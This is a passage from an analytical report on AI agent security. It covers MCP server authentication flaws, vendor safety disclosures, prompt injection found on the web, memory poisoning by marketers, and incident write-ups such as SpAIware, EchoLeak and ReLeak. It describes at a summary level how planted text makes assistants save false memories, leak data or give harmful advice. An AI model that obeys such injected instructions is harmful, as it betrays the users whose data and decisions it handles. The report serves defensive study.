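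The table lists these changes alongside adoption figures from the maintainers and Anthropic. The December 2025 figures come from Model Context Protocol's *MCP Apps* (2026) and the July 2026 figure from Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The download counts are for software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code for building clients and servers. Automated systems download the same code repeatedly, so these counts are better evidence of growth than of how many people use MCP.

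| Version | Rules for logging in to remote servers | Adoption at about that time |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None | A few experimental servers |
| March 2025 | Optional OAuth framework, with dynamic registration | No figure |
| June 2025 | Separate login service, and tokens requested for a named server | No figure |
| November 2025 | New registration method preferred | 10,000 active servers and 97 million downloads a month (December) |
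| July 2026 | More checks, and dynamic registration deprecated | Over 400 million downloads a month |

The Model Context Protocol added authentication after its first adopters had started using it, but before most of its growth. The developers of many of today's servers probably had a standard login procedure available but were not required to use it.

### Counting servers without a login

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, used FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, to look for remote MCP servers. They found 28,715 candidate addresses and sent each one the message an MCP client uses to open a connection. This identified 7,973 live MCP servers. Two researchers checked a random 100 of the 7,973 and found one false match.

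Anyone could use the tools on 3,233 of the servers (40.55%). Another 30.45% used OAuth, and 29% relied on a fixed key or token. The researchers examined a random selection of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one was a company's customer database that its owner had meant to keep internal. Any visitor could access more than 5,000 records with names, email addresses, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

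Servers with a login had problems too. The team tested 119 servers that used OAuth with dynamic registration and found at least one flaw in every one. It reports 325 flaws in total, although its counts by type add up to 335. The table lists the four most common types.

| Flaw | Servers affected (of 119) |
|---|---|
| Lets an unknown client register any return address | 114 |
| Doesn't insist on the one-time secret that ties a login code to the client that requested it | 81 |
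| Doesn't show users where the login code will go | 72 |
| Accepts a return address other than the registered one | 28 |

An attacker can exploit the first flaw by registering a client with a return address they control, then sending a victim a link to the genuine login page. The attack works only if the victim clicks the link and approves the request. The login service then sends the code to the attacker, who can exchange it for a token and use the victim's account through the MCP server. Seven of the nine entries the team obtained in the public vulnerability catalogue concern this flaw.

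The result for all 119 servers doesn't extend to the other OAuth servers. The researchers started with 2,428 and kept only those that offered dynamic registration and could be tested from outside. This excluded 316 with strict company access controls, which may well have been more carefully built. OAuth mistakes are also common outside MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier project, OAuch, which found that 97 of 100 login providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. But attackers could get around the one-time secret on 68% of the MCP servers, compared with 43% of the OAuch providers that supported it.

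### What 380 out of 414 means

In *Exposed by Design*, independent researcher Padilla (2026) found fewer servers but tested them more thoroughly. Padilla ran four scans in July 2026 using eleven sources, including MCP directories, code-sharing sites and public logs of website certificates. The scans confirmed 640 distinct servers, and Padilla's software actively tested 414 of them, for instance by sending their tools hostile input.

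The tests led to 68 vulnerability reports. One server passed search terms straight into a database command, a flaw that parameterised queries prevent. Another would fetch any web address it received, including an internal one where a cloud provider keeps credentials. Both now have fixes. Padilla also counted 687 tools that offered to run commands on the server's computer without requiring a login. A single server can offer many tools, so the number of servers may be lower.

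The 380 that the paper lists under "authentication deficiencies" are servers, not separate findings, and they are the basis for its headline figure that 91.8% of audited servers lacked OAuth. Some of these servers used a fixed token or key instead, so the paper is wrong to call them all "unauthenticated" in its discussion. Only one of Padilla's scans counted servers that required no credential at all, and it found 106 out of 464, or 23%.

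The 91.8% figure is also skewed upwards because Padilla excluded servers that returned an authentication error on first contact. On the other hand, some servers with fixed tokens used predictable or even empty ones, which protect almost nothing.

The table uses the same two measures for both studies.

| Measure | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla |
|---|---|---|
| No credential required | 41% (3,233 of 7,973) | 23% (106 of 464, in one scan) |
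| No OAuth | 70% (5,545 of 7,973) | 92% (380 of 414) |

The two studies located servers in different ways, so neither gives a reliable rate for MCP as a whole. In both, a large minority of the reachable servers accepted requests from anyone.

### When an open server is a problem

Scans from outside can't reach servers on private networks or behind firewalls. They also can't find local servers, which Padilla thinks may be the majority. Their coverage of public servers is patchy too. Censys, another internet search service, listed about 21,000 MCP addresses in May 2026, far more than either study confirmed.

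A server doesn't need a login if it only searches public documentation or reports the weather. An open test server with invented data is also harmless, provided its tools can't reach anything else. Neither study measured the important number, which is how many open servers expose private data or powerful tools. Such servers do exist, since Zhou and colleagues found a customer database and Padilla found tools that run commands. But Zhou and colleagues don't report how many open servers they examined before finding the database.

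Even perfect authentication doesn't stop prompt injection, because an agent following instructions from a malicious email still sends its requests with a valid token.

### How fast new versions spread, and what the old ones cost

Neither study tracked when individual servers adopted a new specification, so the evidence on adoption is indirect. In January 2026, two months after the November version came out, Stack Overflow (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented. WorkOS (2026) reported in September 2026 that many developers still didn't name the server when asking for a token or check that a token was meant for that server, both of which the June 2025 version required. WorkOS sells login software and gives no count, so its report is weak evidence.

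Padilla's scans suggest that many servers disappear before anyone would upgrade them. Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later, which Padilla attributes mainly to short-lived tests and temporary hosting. Only 9 of the 41 servers with the most serious risk rating disappeared. Servers built on newer software may therefore replace the temporary ones, while some of the most dangerous remain online.

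The maintainers keep old methods working so that existing clients and servers can still connect, but this leaves known weaknesses in place. For example, a client that uses many servers can be tricked into sending one login service's code to another. To prevent this, one of the July 2026 checks requires the client to compare the identity stated in a login service's reply with the service it expected. But many older login services don't state their identity, so the client must still accept a reply without one unless the service has announced that it always includes it. The maintainers expect to make the identity compulsory in a later version.

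Dynamic registration, the source of the most common flaw in Zhou and colleagues' tests, also remains available. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes a policy that requires maintainers to wait at least twelve months before removing a deprecated feature. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules the next versions for March and September 2027, so September is the earliest regular release that could remove dynamic registration. Servers that already use it could continue to do so after that.

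Compatibility also takes engineering work. The official Ruby SDK now runs the old and new ways of connecting side by side, and its developers test it against both specifications. The Agentic AI Foundation expected the July changes to require only modest updates to simple lookup servers, but a broader review of remote servers and servers that track sessions.

In July 2026 the maintainers broke compatibility to remove the opening handshake and the built-in sessions, which had made it awkward to spread traffic over many machines. Model Context Protocol (2026) called this a foundational change that "needed a clean break". The maintainers could have required a login for remote servers in the same release, with an exception for public tools, but didn't.

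### The case for starting simple

In the Model Context Protocol's anniversary post, community lead Tadas Antanavicius credits the project's success partly to "not designing ahead of need". Another maintainer, Ola Hungerford, writes that "the looseness created velocity" and describes a flood of contributions. A standard is useful only if many people adopt it, and a long list of login requirements might have put off the hobbyists and small companies who built the early servers.

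The trouble with dynamic registration supports this view. The maintainers chose it in March 2025 to make connecting easy, but within eight months developer feedback had led them to prefer another method. If they had included a full login system in the first version, they would probably have made the same mistake earlier.

But they didn't need a finished login system to set a safer default. The SDKs could have refused network connections that lacked a password or key unless the developer turned this protection off. Developers of local servers would not have noticed, and a public demonstration would have needed one extra setting. Padilla now recommends a similar default, with OAuth. Padilla also compares MCP to Elasticsearch and Redis, two database programs that originally accepted network connections without a login and later needed a large clean-up.

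### A better standard with the same servers

Zhou and colleagues blame the flaws partly on how quickly the specification changed, and think many developers implemented only enough of OAuth to make connections work. Every version of the specification allows a developer to run a remote server without a login, so Zhou and colleagues are wrong to describe OAuth as mandatory for remote connections since March 2025.

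Retrofitting authentication to MCP depends on many separate developers, as it did with databases. The maintainers can publish a better rule, but each server's owner has to apply it, and an owner who does nothing usually notices no difference because clients still connect. The draft of the next MCP version so far contains only minor changes, none of which makes a login compulsory.

Safer defaults in the SDKs and on hosting platforms would probably do more than another revision of the specification, because so many servers are new. They wouldn't help with servers that stay online for years. The companies behind the most popular clients could press the owners of those servers to act by refusing to connect to any server that offers powerful tools without a login. But an attacker could still connect with another client, so the server would stay exposed until its owner fixed it or shut it down.

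## Reviews of agents on the market and surveys of their users

Outsiders mostly depend on what vendors publish and what customers report about themselves to learn how a commercial agent protects a mailbox or its memory, because internet scans like those researchers ran on MCP servers can't show this. Reviews and surveys that collect this information cover many more products and companies than the experiments did, but the people who compile them don't test the agents.

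### Thirty products and their public documents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. The researchers used language models to suggest 95 candidates, then kept those that could do general tasks with little supervision, needed no programming, and either attracted wide public interest or came from a large or prominent developer. Twelve of the 30 are chat products such as ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code, and five are browser agents such as Perplexity Comet. The other 13 are enterprise platforms such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, which companies use to build agents for their own work.

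The researchers read public documents and tried some demos, but they didn't attack the agents or measure the agents' behavior. Each expert covered the same subjects for all 30 products, and a colleague reviewed every entry. Developers had four weeks to send corrections, and only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Eight of the 45 facts in the Index concern safety, which makes 240 entries across 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of them (56%), compared with 17% of all 1,350 entries. The missing share was highest for enterprise platforms (66%) and lowest for chat products (44%). Some enterprise agents start work by themselves when an email arrives, so their buyers have particular reason to want this information.

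| What the public documents show | Products (of 30) |
|---|---|
| A bug bounty or other programme for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |
| Built-in limits on tools and permissions | 8 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |

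The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 products. Only four products have their own system card, which is a developer's report on a system's risks and how it performed in tests. These are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

Most of the other products run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and those companies publish tests of their models. But those tests are a poor guide to what happens once a vendor connects the model to tools and a memory. In Dash and colleagues' memory experiments, for example, the same model was far easier to attack in Hermes than in OpenClaw.

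### What an empty entry means

A "None found" entry in the Index doesn't prove that a protection is missing, since the Index uses "None" for confirmed absences. For example, the security firm PacketLabs looked for ways to break into Breeze, HubSpot's platform for building business agents, but HubSpot published neither the methods nor the results of the test. HubSpot also documents no sandbox for Breeze agents, but they work mainly on a company's internal databases, which limits the harm they can do elsewhere.

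A product's documentation can also make it look safer than it is in use. Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight safety facts, but its sandbox is optional and gives no protection to users who never switch it on.

The number of empty entries depends partly on the researchers' judgement. The University of Cambridge's announcement, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gives 198, while the later version of the paper gives 227.

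The Index gives some support to the claim that vendors put capability before security, but less than the 135 gaps suggest. Vendors reported capability benchmarks for only nine of the 30 products, the same number for which they documented a sandbox. Many vendors publish little technical evidence of any kind, whereas a company that cared only about performance would presumably advertise its scores.

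Developers advertise what an agent can do through product pages and demonstrations as well as benchmarks, and Leon Staufer, who led the project, says they are "much more forthcoming" about capabilities than about safety. The fairest comparison is probably between capability and safety test results. Nine products had capability scores, five had results from the developer's own safety tests, and three had documented testing by outsiders. Developers disclosed capability results more often than safety results, but this doesn't show whether they worked on capability before safety.

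Enterprise vendors tend to offer compliance certificates. Twenty-five of the 30 products had at least one documented standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, which cover how a company manages security and handles data. A certificate can reassure a buyer that the vendor manages its passwords properly, but it doesn't show whether the agent will follow instructions hidden in a document such as an invoice.

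The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* describes the Index as a snapshot from the end of 2025, so it misses most of agents' growth in 2026, including OpenClaw's. The closest later evidence is the source-code review by Barbaste and colleagues, who found a built-in sandbox in six of eleven harnesses in July 2026. That is a higher share than the Index's nine of 30, but it doesn't establish an improvement, because most of the harnesses they reviewed were for coding, where sandboxes are more common.

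### Hidden instructions on the open web

Weak protection does little harm until somebody attacks. In April 2026, Google published a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of websites whose monthly snapshots hold two to three billion pages each. The search had three steps:

1. Software looked for well-known phrases, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions.
2. Google's Gemini model judged what each suspicious passage was for and whether it belonged on the page.
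3. People reviewed the results.

The last two steps were necessary because most of the matches were harmless. Articles about prompt injection naturally quote examples of it.

Many of the real injections were pranks, such as invisible text telling an AI assistant to change its tone. Some site owners wanted assistants to add useful context to their summaries, and others wanted them to recommend the owner's business. One page was designed to lure AI readers to a second page that never finishes loading. A few injections were meant to steal data, and several sites contained commands to delete all the files on the user's computer. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and found few signs of the more advanced attacks that researchers had already published.

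The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also doesn't say whether the later snapshot contained more pages. The figure is evidence that interest was growing, but it doesn't measure how likely an agent is to encounter a malicious page.

The search probably missed the most capable attackers. Common Crawl leaves out private email, most social media and anything behind a login. A search for familiar phrases is also more likely to find clumsy attacks. It would have missed the fake bill that worked in Ma and colleagues' experiments, for example.

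The security company Forcepoint reached similar conclusions in its own search. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither company found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. But Forcepoint saw the same templates on several websites and took this as a sign that some attackers were using shared tools.

### Businesses that plant memories

There is more direct evidence of marketing departments trying to alter agents' memories. Microsoft (2026) described the practice in February and called it "AI Recommendation Poisoning".

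A "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website can open a link to the visitor's own AI assistant, with a prompt already filled in to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source in future conversations. If the assistant saves the second instruction, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button. A firm that asks its assistant to suggest suppliers could then get a biased list even though nobody has broken into its systems.

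Microsoft's researchers examined AI-related links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 real businesses. The businesses were in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one of them sold security products. Some wrote prompts that insert whole paragraphs of advertising copy into the assistant's memory. Microsoft traced the trend to free, ready-made tools, which their makers promote as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs", a way to rank higher in AI answers.

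Microsoft counted attempts, measured by the number of distinct prompts rather than the number of people who clicked them. It reports that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and changed over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce problems people had reported in its own Copilot. Thirty-one companies are too few to establish its view that the technique is already widespread, although the free tools make it plausible.

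The finding still matters because it shows memory poisoning outside the laboratory. It also exposes a gap in one of the better defences. Das and colleagues had cut attacks sharply by letting an assistant save only what the user wrote, but a prompt from one of these buttons arrives in the user's own message box, so the assistant would treat it as the user's words. CaMeL trusts the user's prompt in the same way. The harness would have to record that the text came from a link to distinguish it from what the user typed.

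Vendors created this vulnerability by combining two convenient features, links that fill in a prompt and a memory that accepts requests in ordinary language. It should be fairly easy to fix compared with the architectural problems. For example, a vendor could require the user's confirmation before a pre-filled prompt changes the memory.

### Survey figures that seem to conflict

Published figures for how many companies control their agents vary so widely that they appear to contradict each other. TechTarget's *AI agents are running wild* (2026) reports that 80% of Fortune 500 companies are deploying agents but only 47% have formal security controls, citing Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* report of February 2026. TechRadar's *How AI agents are wrecking havoc in legacy security setups* (2026) repeats the 80% figure and puts the share with full security approval at 14%, citing the email-security company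 Mimecast.

Both figures could be true, because TechTarget's 47% seems to be a share of companies and TechRadar's 14% a share of agents, though the wording leaves room for doubt. A company that runs ten agents, has a written set of controls, and has completed a full security review for only one agent would count as a success in TechTarget's figure, while nine of its agents would count as failures in TechRadar's.

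Neither article gives the number of people questioned or the wording of the question, so neither figure can be used as an estimate. Both publishers of the underlying numbers sell security products, and an executive at TrustLogix, another security company, wrote the TechRadar article.

A briefing from the AIUC-1 Consortium, which promotes a security standard for AI agents, has similar problems. As Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* describes it, 80% of organisations reported risky behaviour by agents, such as unauthorised access to systems. That figure includes any organisation that noticed such behaviour, whether or not it caused a loss. Only 21% of executives reported complete visibility into what their agents could access and do, but complete visibility is a high bar, and many executives might say they lack it for their human staff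 too.

Adoption figures also depend on what counts as adoption. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. A trial by one employee would meet that threshold, and the figure doesn't measure how many agents have access to a company's bank account.

IBM-sponsored surveys describe their samples and methods much more fully. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviews people at organisations that have had a data breach, and IBM analyses and publishes the results. In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), 40% of organisations reported using access controls on AI models and data. Among those whose AI models or applications had been the target of a breach, only 8% had proper controls by the study's standard.

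| Figure | Share of what | What they had | Publisher's commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% (TechTarget) | Companies, apparently | Formal security controls | Microsoft sells AI security products |
| 14% (TechRadar) | Agents, apparently | Full security approval | Mimecast sells email security |
| 21% (Help Net Security) | Executives | Complete visibility into agents' access and activity | The consortium promotes a security standard |
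| 40% (IBM) | Organisations with any data breach | Access controls on AI models and data | IBM sells access-control products |
| 8% (IBM) | Organisations with a breach of their AI | Proper AI access controls | IBM sells access-control products |

All five figures come from organisations that benefit when companies worry about AI security. The figures may still be accurate, but their publishers have a reason to choose strict definitions and to put the worst result in the headline.

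### What breached organisations reported

The table below compares two years of the study. The 2025 figures come from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), and most of the 2026 figures come from ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), which examines the next report closely. "Shadow AI" means AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval.

| Measure | 2025 report | 2026 report |
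|---|---|---|
| Organisations studied, all with a data breach | 600 | 602 |
| Had a breach of an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
| Lacked proper AI access controls, among those with such a breach | 97% | 92% |
| Had no finished AI governance policy | 63% | 68% |
| Had a security incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost of a breach, all organisations | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
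| Average cost of a breach involving shadow AI | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |

The 97% is the most quoted of these numbers, and it comes from about 78 organisations, of which about 76 lacked proper controls. It doesn't establish that missing controls cause breaches, because every organisation in the study had suffered a breach of some kind and there were no unharmed ones to compare them with. People who have just investigated a break-in are also likely to conclude that their controls weren't proper.

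The gap between 8% and 40% in the 2026 study is somewhat better evidence, because it compares organisations whose AI was breached with all breached organisations. But the two questions were worded differently, and hindsight could explain part of the difference.

Changes from year to year need similar care, because Ponemon recruits a different set of organisations each time. The share without a finished AI governance policy rose from 63% to 68%. In ComplexDiscovery's breakdown, the rise came from organisations still drafting a policy, whose share grew from 22% to 33%, while the share with no policy at all fell from 41% to 35%. Five of the six specific measures that both studies asked about became less common, though no individual company is known to have dropped one. For example, among organisations with a finished policy, 45% reported strict approval for new AI systems in the 2025 study and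 38% did in the 2026 study.

Little of this concerns agents specifically, since an "AI model or application" may be a customer-service chatbot or a program that predicts sales. The most relevant question was about "non-human identities", the credentials that machines and agents use to log in. According to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), 46% of organisations secured these in their AI work. Only 36% of that group, or about one organisation in six overall, monitored how the credentials were being used. The harness's outer defences depend on this kind of control.

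The two leading reported causes of AI breaches are also in the software around the model. IBM (2026) attributes 27% of cases to compromised plug-ins, applications and programming interfaces, and the same share to badly configured cloud services. Companies already know how to fix these weaknesses. These findings fit the argument for enforcing security outside the model, although the survey wasn't designed to test it.

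Prompt injection appears to be rarer but expensive. In the 2025 study, 17% of the organisations with an AI breach reported it, or about 13 of the 600. In 2026, prompt injection breaches cost an average of $5.89 million, compared with $4.37 million for compromised plug-ins and applications. If the 2026 group was similarly small, one bad case could have changed the average a great deal.

### The $670,000 figure

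IBM's 2025 study found that breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at organisations with a high level of shadow AI and $4.07 million at those with little or none. Articles about AI agents often cite the $670,000 difference as the cost of neglecting security.

Some articles have since given the number other meanings. The Help Net Security article on the AIUC-1 briefing describes it as the extra cost of a shadow-AI breach over a standard incident. But in the same study, breaches that involved shadow AI cost only about $200,000 more than the overall average. IBM's own web article, *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2025), describes the $670,000 as an addition to the global average, although $4.74 million is only $300,000 above that average.

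The 2026 study found that breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $5.39 million, which was $400,000 above the overall average, up from $200,000. Comparing the $400,000 with the earlier $670,000 figure would wrongly suggest that the problem had shrunk. Shadow-AI breaches cost $760,000 more than a year earlier, but the average cost of all breaches also rose, by $550,000.

None of these gaps shows that shadow AI caused the extra cost. Companies with a lot of shadow AI may be larger or careless in other ways. Differences in country alone could also produce a gap of this size. In the 2025 study, the average breach cost $10.22 million in the United States and about $3.7 million elsewhere (calculated from the report's country figures). If American firms made up 16% of the high-use group and 6% of the other, that would produce a difference of about $650,000. The real proportions may be quite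 different, but comparing averages can't rule this out.

The amounts are estimates. Interviewees marked a position on a number line for each kind of cost, and ComplexDiscovery notes that the researchers extrapolated the totals instead of taking them from financial records. The sample wasn't random, so nobody can calculate a margin of error.

Even an exact figure for shadow AI would not measure the cost of retrofitting an agent. IBM defines shadow AI as workers downloading or using unapproved internet-based tools. That includes an employee pasting customer records into an unapproved chatbot, and redesigning the firm's approved invoice agent would not prevent this.

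The study also counts a different kind of expense. Its costs fall into four groups:

- finding and investigating the breach;
- notifying regulators and the people affected;
- helping those people, along with legal costs and fines;
- lost business.

In the vendor's choice between shipping early and waiting, these expenses are part of L, the expected loss from attacks. Rebuilding the agent is part of Rt, the cost of securing it later. Ponemon asked breached organisations about their losses, so its count omits most of Rt, which would fall on the vendor's engineers. The count also excludes companies' spending on better security governance.

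The figures can't supply a full value for L. Expected loss depends on how often breaches happen, which a study of only breached organisations can't measure. Such a study also leaves out most of what other people lose. When a customer's stolen details lead to fraud, these studies mainly count what the organisation spends on notification letters and credit monitoring, and the sales it loses. In the 2025 study, 45% of organisations said they had raised their prices because of the breach, so customers also paid part of the costs that were counted.

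Estimating Rt would require vendors' own records of engineering time, lost compatibility and the work customers do to switch over. Good evidence on whether the work is worthwhile is also missing. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab and contributed to the AIUC-1 briefing, told Help Net Security that no large, long-running studies yet compare incident rates between companies with specific technical controls and those with only general policies.

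## Incident reports: what was patched, how fast, and what remained

An incident report follows one failure in a named product, often with the dates when it was reported and fixed, whereas surveys average over many companies. Most of the well-known reports about agents describe demonstrations, in which a researcher attacks a test account, tells the vendor and publishes the method after the repair. Far fewer describe attacks with victims. In the one with the best-documented victims, thieves stole access tokens from the chat agent Drift without needing to fool a model.

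| Case | Reported and fixed | Design choice behind it | What the repair did | Researchers' advice on memories already stored | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpAIware, ChatGPT (demonstration) | June 2024; September 2024 | Outside text could save memories | Closed one way of sending data out | Review them and delete suspicious ones | None |
| Amazon Bedrock Agents (demonstration) | Published October 2025; no patch | Session summaries become standing instructions | No change, but customers can switch on existing filters | None | None |
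| ZombieAgent, ChatGPT (demonstration) | 26 September 2025; 16 December 2025 | Memories could steer the use of connected accounts | No details published with the report | None | None |
| MemoryTrap, Claude Code (demonstration) | Report date not given; fixed by April 2026 | Memory files had the authority of the system prompt | Changed the design | None | None |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (demonstration) | January 2025; by June 2025 | One assistant reads outside email and internal files | Closed one way of sending data out | No memory involved | None |
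| Malicious skills, OpenClaw (attack) | From February 2026; removals continued after May | Skills run with the agent's full authority | Added scanning to the store | No memory involved | Victims not counted |
| Salesloft Drift (attack) | Theft 8–18 August 2025; tokens cancelled 20 August | One vendor held access tokens for many customers | Cancelled the tokens | No memory involved | Company data; over 700 organisations potentially affected |

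### Memories that outlast the repair

SpAIware combined two weaknesses, and OpenAI fixed one of them. Johann Rehberger, who discovered the attack, describes it in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. In April 2023, he reported that ChatGPT could leak a conversation by displaying an image from an attacker's server. OpenAI added a check that December, but each app had to run it separately, and only the web version did. The iPhone app stayed vulnerable, and new apps for macOS and Android came out in 2024 with the same flaw.

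ChatGPT had a memory feature by then, and in May 2024 Rehberger reported that a web page could save false memories in it. OpenAI closed the report, classing it as a model safety issue rather than a security one. In June he combined this weakness with the image route, so that a single hostile page could plant an instruction to leak every later conversation. OpenAI blocked the image route in the macOS app in September, about three months after the June report and 17 months after the first report of that route.

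Outside pages could still write to the memory afterwards. OpenAI had extended the memory feature to its Free, Plus, Team and Enterprise accounts at the start of that month, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). It did so while a reported weakness in the feature remained open, although it evidently didn't regard the weakness as a security flaw.

Rehberger advised users to review their saved memories regularly. Deleting the conversation in which the attack happened doesn't remove the memories it produced. The user has to delete those separately, as OpenAI explained in a statement in Masterhacks' *Vulnerabilidad de ChatGPT en macOS podría haber habilitado spyware a largo plazo*.

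A year later OpenAI had more defenses in place, and Radware's *ZombieAgent* (unrelated to the research paper *Zombie Agents*) lists several. ChatGPT no longer altered links, couldn't use its memory in a chat where it had already used a connected account such as Gmail, and couldn't open an attacker's links from memory. But it could still read its memory first and open the mailbox afterwards. Radware used a shared file to plant an instruction that made ChatGPT open an email from the attacker before every reply.

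OpenAI fixed the flaw 81 days after the report. Radware doesn't explain what changed, or whether OpenAI looked for instructions that somebody else might already have planted. The researchers also altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. This attack doesn't require data to leave the account, so blocking outbound data wouldn't prevent it. The same is true of planting a false note about a supplier's bank account.

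Amazon's case ended without a patch. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, built a travel assistant on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for making agents. At the end of each session, a model summarises the conversation, and the harness adds the summary to the agent's standing instructions for the next session. Text on a hostile web page inserted an instruction into the summary. When the user returned days later to book a trip, the assistant booked it and silently sent the details to the attacker. Developers can have Amazon keep these summaries for up to 365 days.

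Unit 42 doesn't call this a flaw in Amazon's platform. The team had left Amazon's filter for prompt attacks switched off, and Amazon replied that customers can easily reduce the risk by switching it on. Unit 42 agrees that the built-in protections stop this particular attack. But customers still have to discover that the filter matters, and in the memory experiments, filters missed many poisoned entries that read like ordinary facts. The convenient set-up was also the weaker one in a later test of AgentCore, another Amazon service for agents, where Unit 42 found that permissions the starter toolkit creates automatically put agents' stored conversations at risk.

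Of the four memory cases, only Claude Code's has a documented design change. Researchers at Cisco showed that if a user let Claude install a package from an untrusted project, the package could rewrite Claude's memory files in every project. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of these files into the system prompt, so the model treated them as rules. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to keep a secret key, it recommended putting the key in the shared source code and gave no warning. Version 2.1.50 removed users' memories from the system prompt. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (April 2026) described the attack as already disclosed and fixed.

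The change applies to every memory, so it protects against more than one attack route. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, one of the Cisco researchers calls it "the right fix for the path we found", but warns that many tools still trust whatever they have stored. Anthropic told Cisco that it regards anything running under the user's own account as trusted, and that users must vet the packages they install. Anthropic has a point, because a hostile package with that much access could steal files without touching the agent's memory. But poisoning the memory lets an attacker keep feeding the user bad advice that looks like the agent's own opinion.

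Moving the files also doesn't clean them. Cisco's test package had changed Claude's general settings, and it had altered the user's command-line configuration to turn memory back on if the user disabled it. Emptying only the memory files would have left these changes in place.

In these cases, the usual advice is for users to review the memories already stored. Microsoft gave the same advice to people who might have clicked one of the "Summarize with AI" buttons that plant recommendations, and suggested clearing the memory from time to time. It also conceded that users who suspect a problem may not know how to check. Its search tools for company security teams use up to 30 days of records to find who received or clicked a suspicious link, but they can't identify what an assistant saved. Users can reasonably read through twenty saved facts, but reviewing a year of an office agent's notes is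 much harder, especially when the false entry is a single plausible account number.

### One weakness in Copilot, patched repeatedly

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats. In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security reported EchoLeak, an attack in which hidden text in an incoming email could make Copilot send internal data to an outsider without the victim clicking anything. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) in June that it had fixed the problem and that no customers were affected. The fix took nearly five months, which Aim's co-founder called very long. TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent* reports that Microsoft had a fix ready in April but held it back after its engineers found further flaws in May.

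In *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, Willison described EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already found in a dozen products. Each of those products gave one assistant private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. Microsoft could have learned about that combination from other vendors' mistakes.

After EchoLeak, Microsoft restricted the servers from which a browser showing Copilot's answers could load images. More reports followed:

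- Reprompt reached Microsoft in August 2025 and was patched in January 2026, according to The Next Web.
- SearchLeak, which became public in June 2026, let an attacker take emails, calendar entries and files after one click on a genuine Microsoft link. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes a repair on Microsoft's own servers, so customers had nothing to install.
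- ReLeak, a set of three flaws reported in December 2026, got round the restriction that followed EchoLeak.

ReLeak is the clearest sign that the original weakness had survived. The new restriction applied only to the browser. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains that researchers at Cato AI Labs got other Microsoft services to contact the attacker's server, including the one that inspects files saved to OneDrive. Copilot's defences against hidden instructions had improved, and it refused a direct command, but it obeyed when the researchers presented the same command as a routine business requirement. Microsoft patched all three flaws, but nothing in these accounts suggests that it separated outside text from private data, the combination that made each attack possible.

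Memory made some of these attacks last. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Rehberger describes repeating the SpAIware pattern on Microsoft's assistant once it too had a memory. In August 2026 the security firm Varonis published *CoSnitch*, on a one-click attack against Copilot Personal, the consumer version. According to UNU, the United Nations University, a web page could also plant memories there that survived password changes, sign-outs and a switch to another device. Users could reliably remove them only by reviewing and resetting the memory by hand. Changing the password, which most people would try first, doesn't help because the attacker isn't using it.

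Varonis had reported CoSnitch in December 2025, so the repair took about eight months. Reprompt and EchoLeak each took about five months. All three repairs took longer than the 90 days Anthropic has until now allowed before publishing serious flaws it finds in other people's software.

Reports about Copilot need careful comparison, because Rehberger counts more than 80 Microsoft products with that name, and a flaw in the consumer version doesn't mean that an old flaw has returned in the office version. A widely used assistant also attracts more researchers, who get ideas about where to look next from every published flaw. Researchers may simply not have examined a rival that has no reported flaws. But more attention from researchers doesn't explain why ReLeak defeated a defence added after EchoLeak.

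### Attacks with real victims

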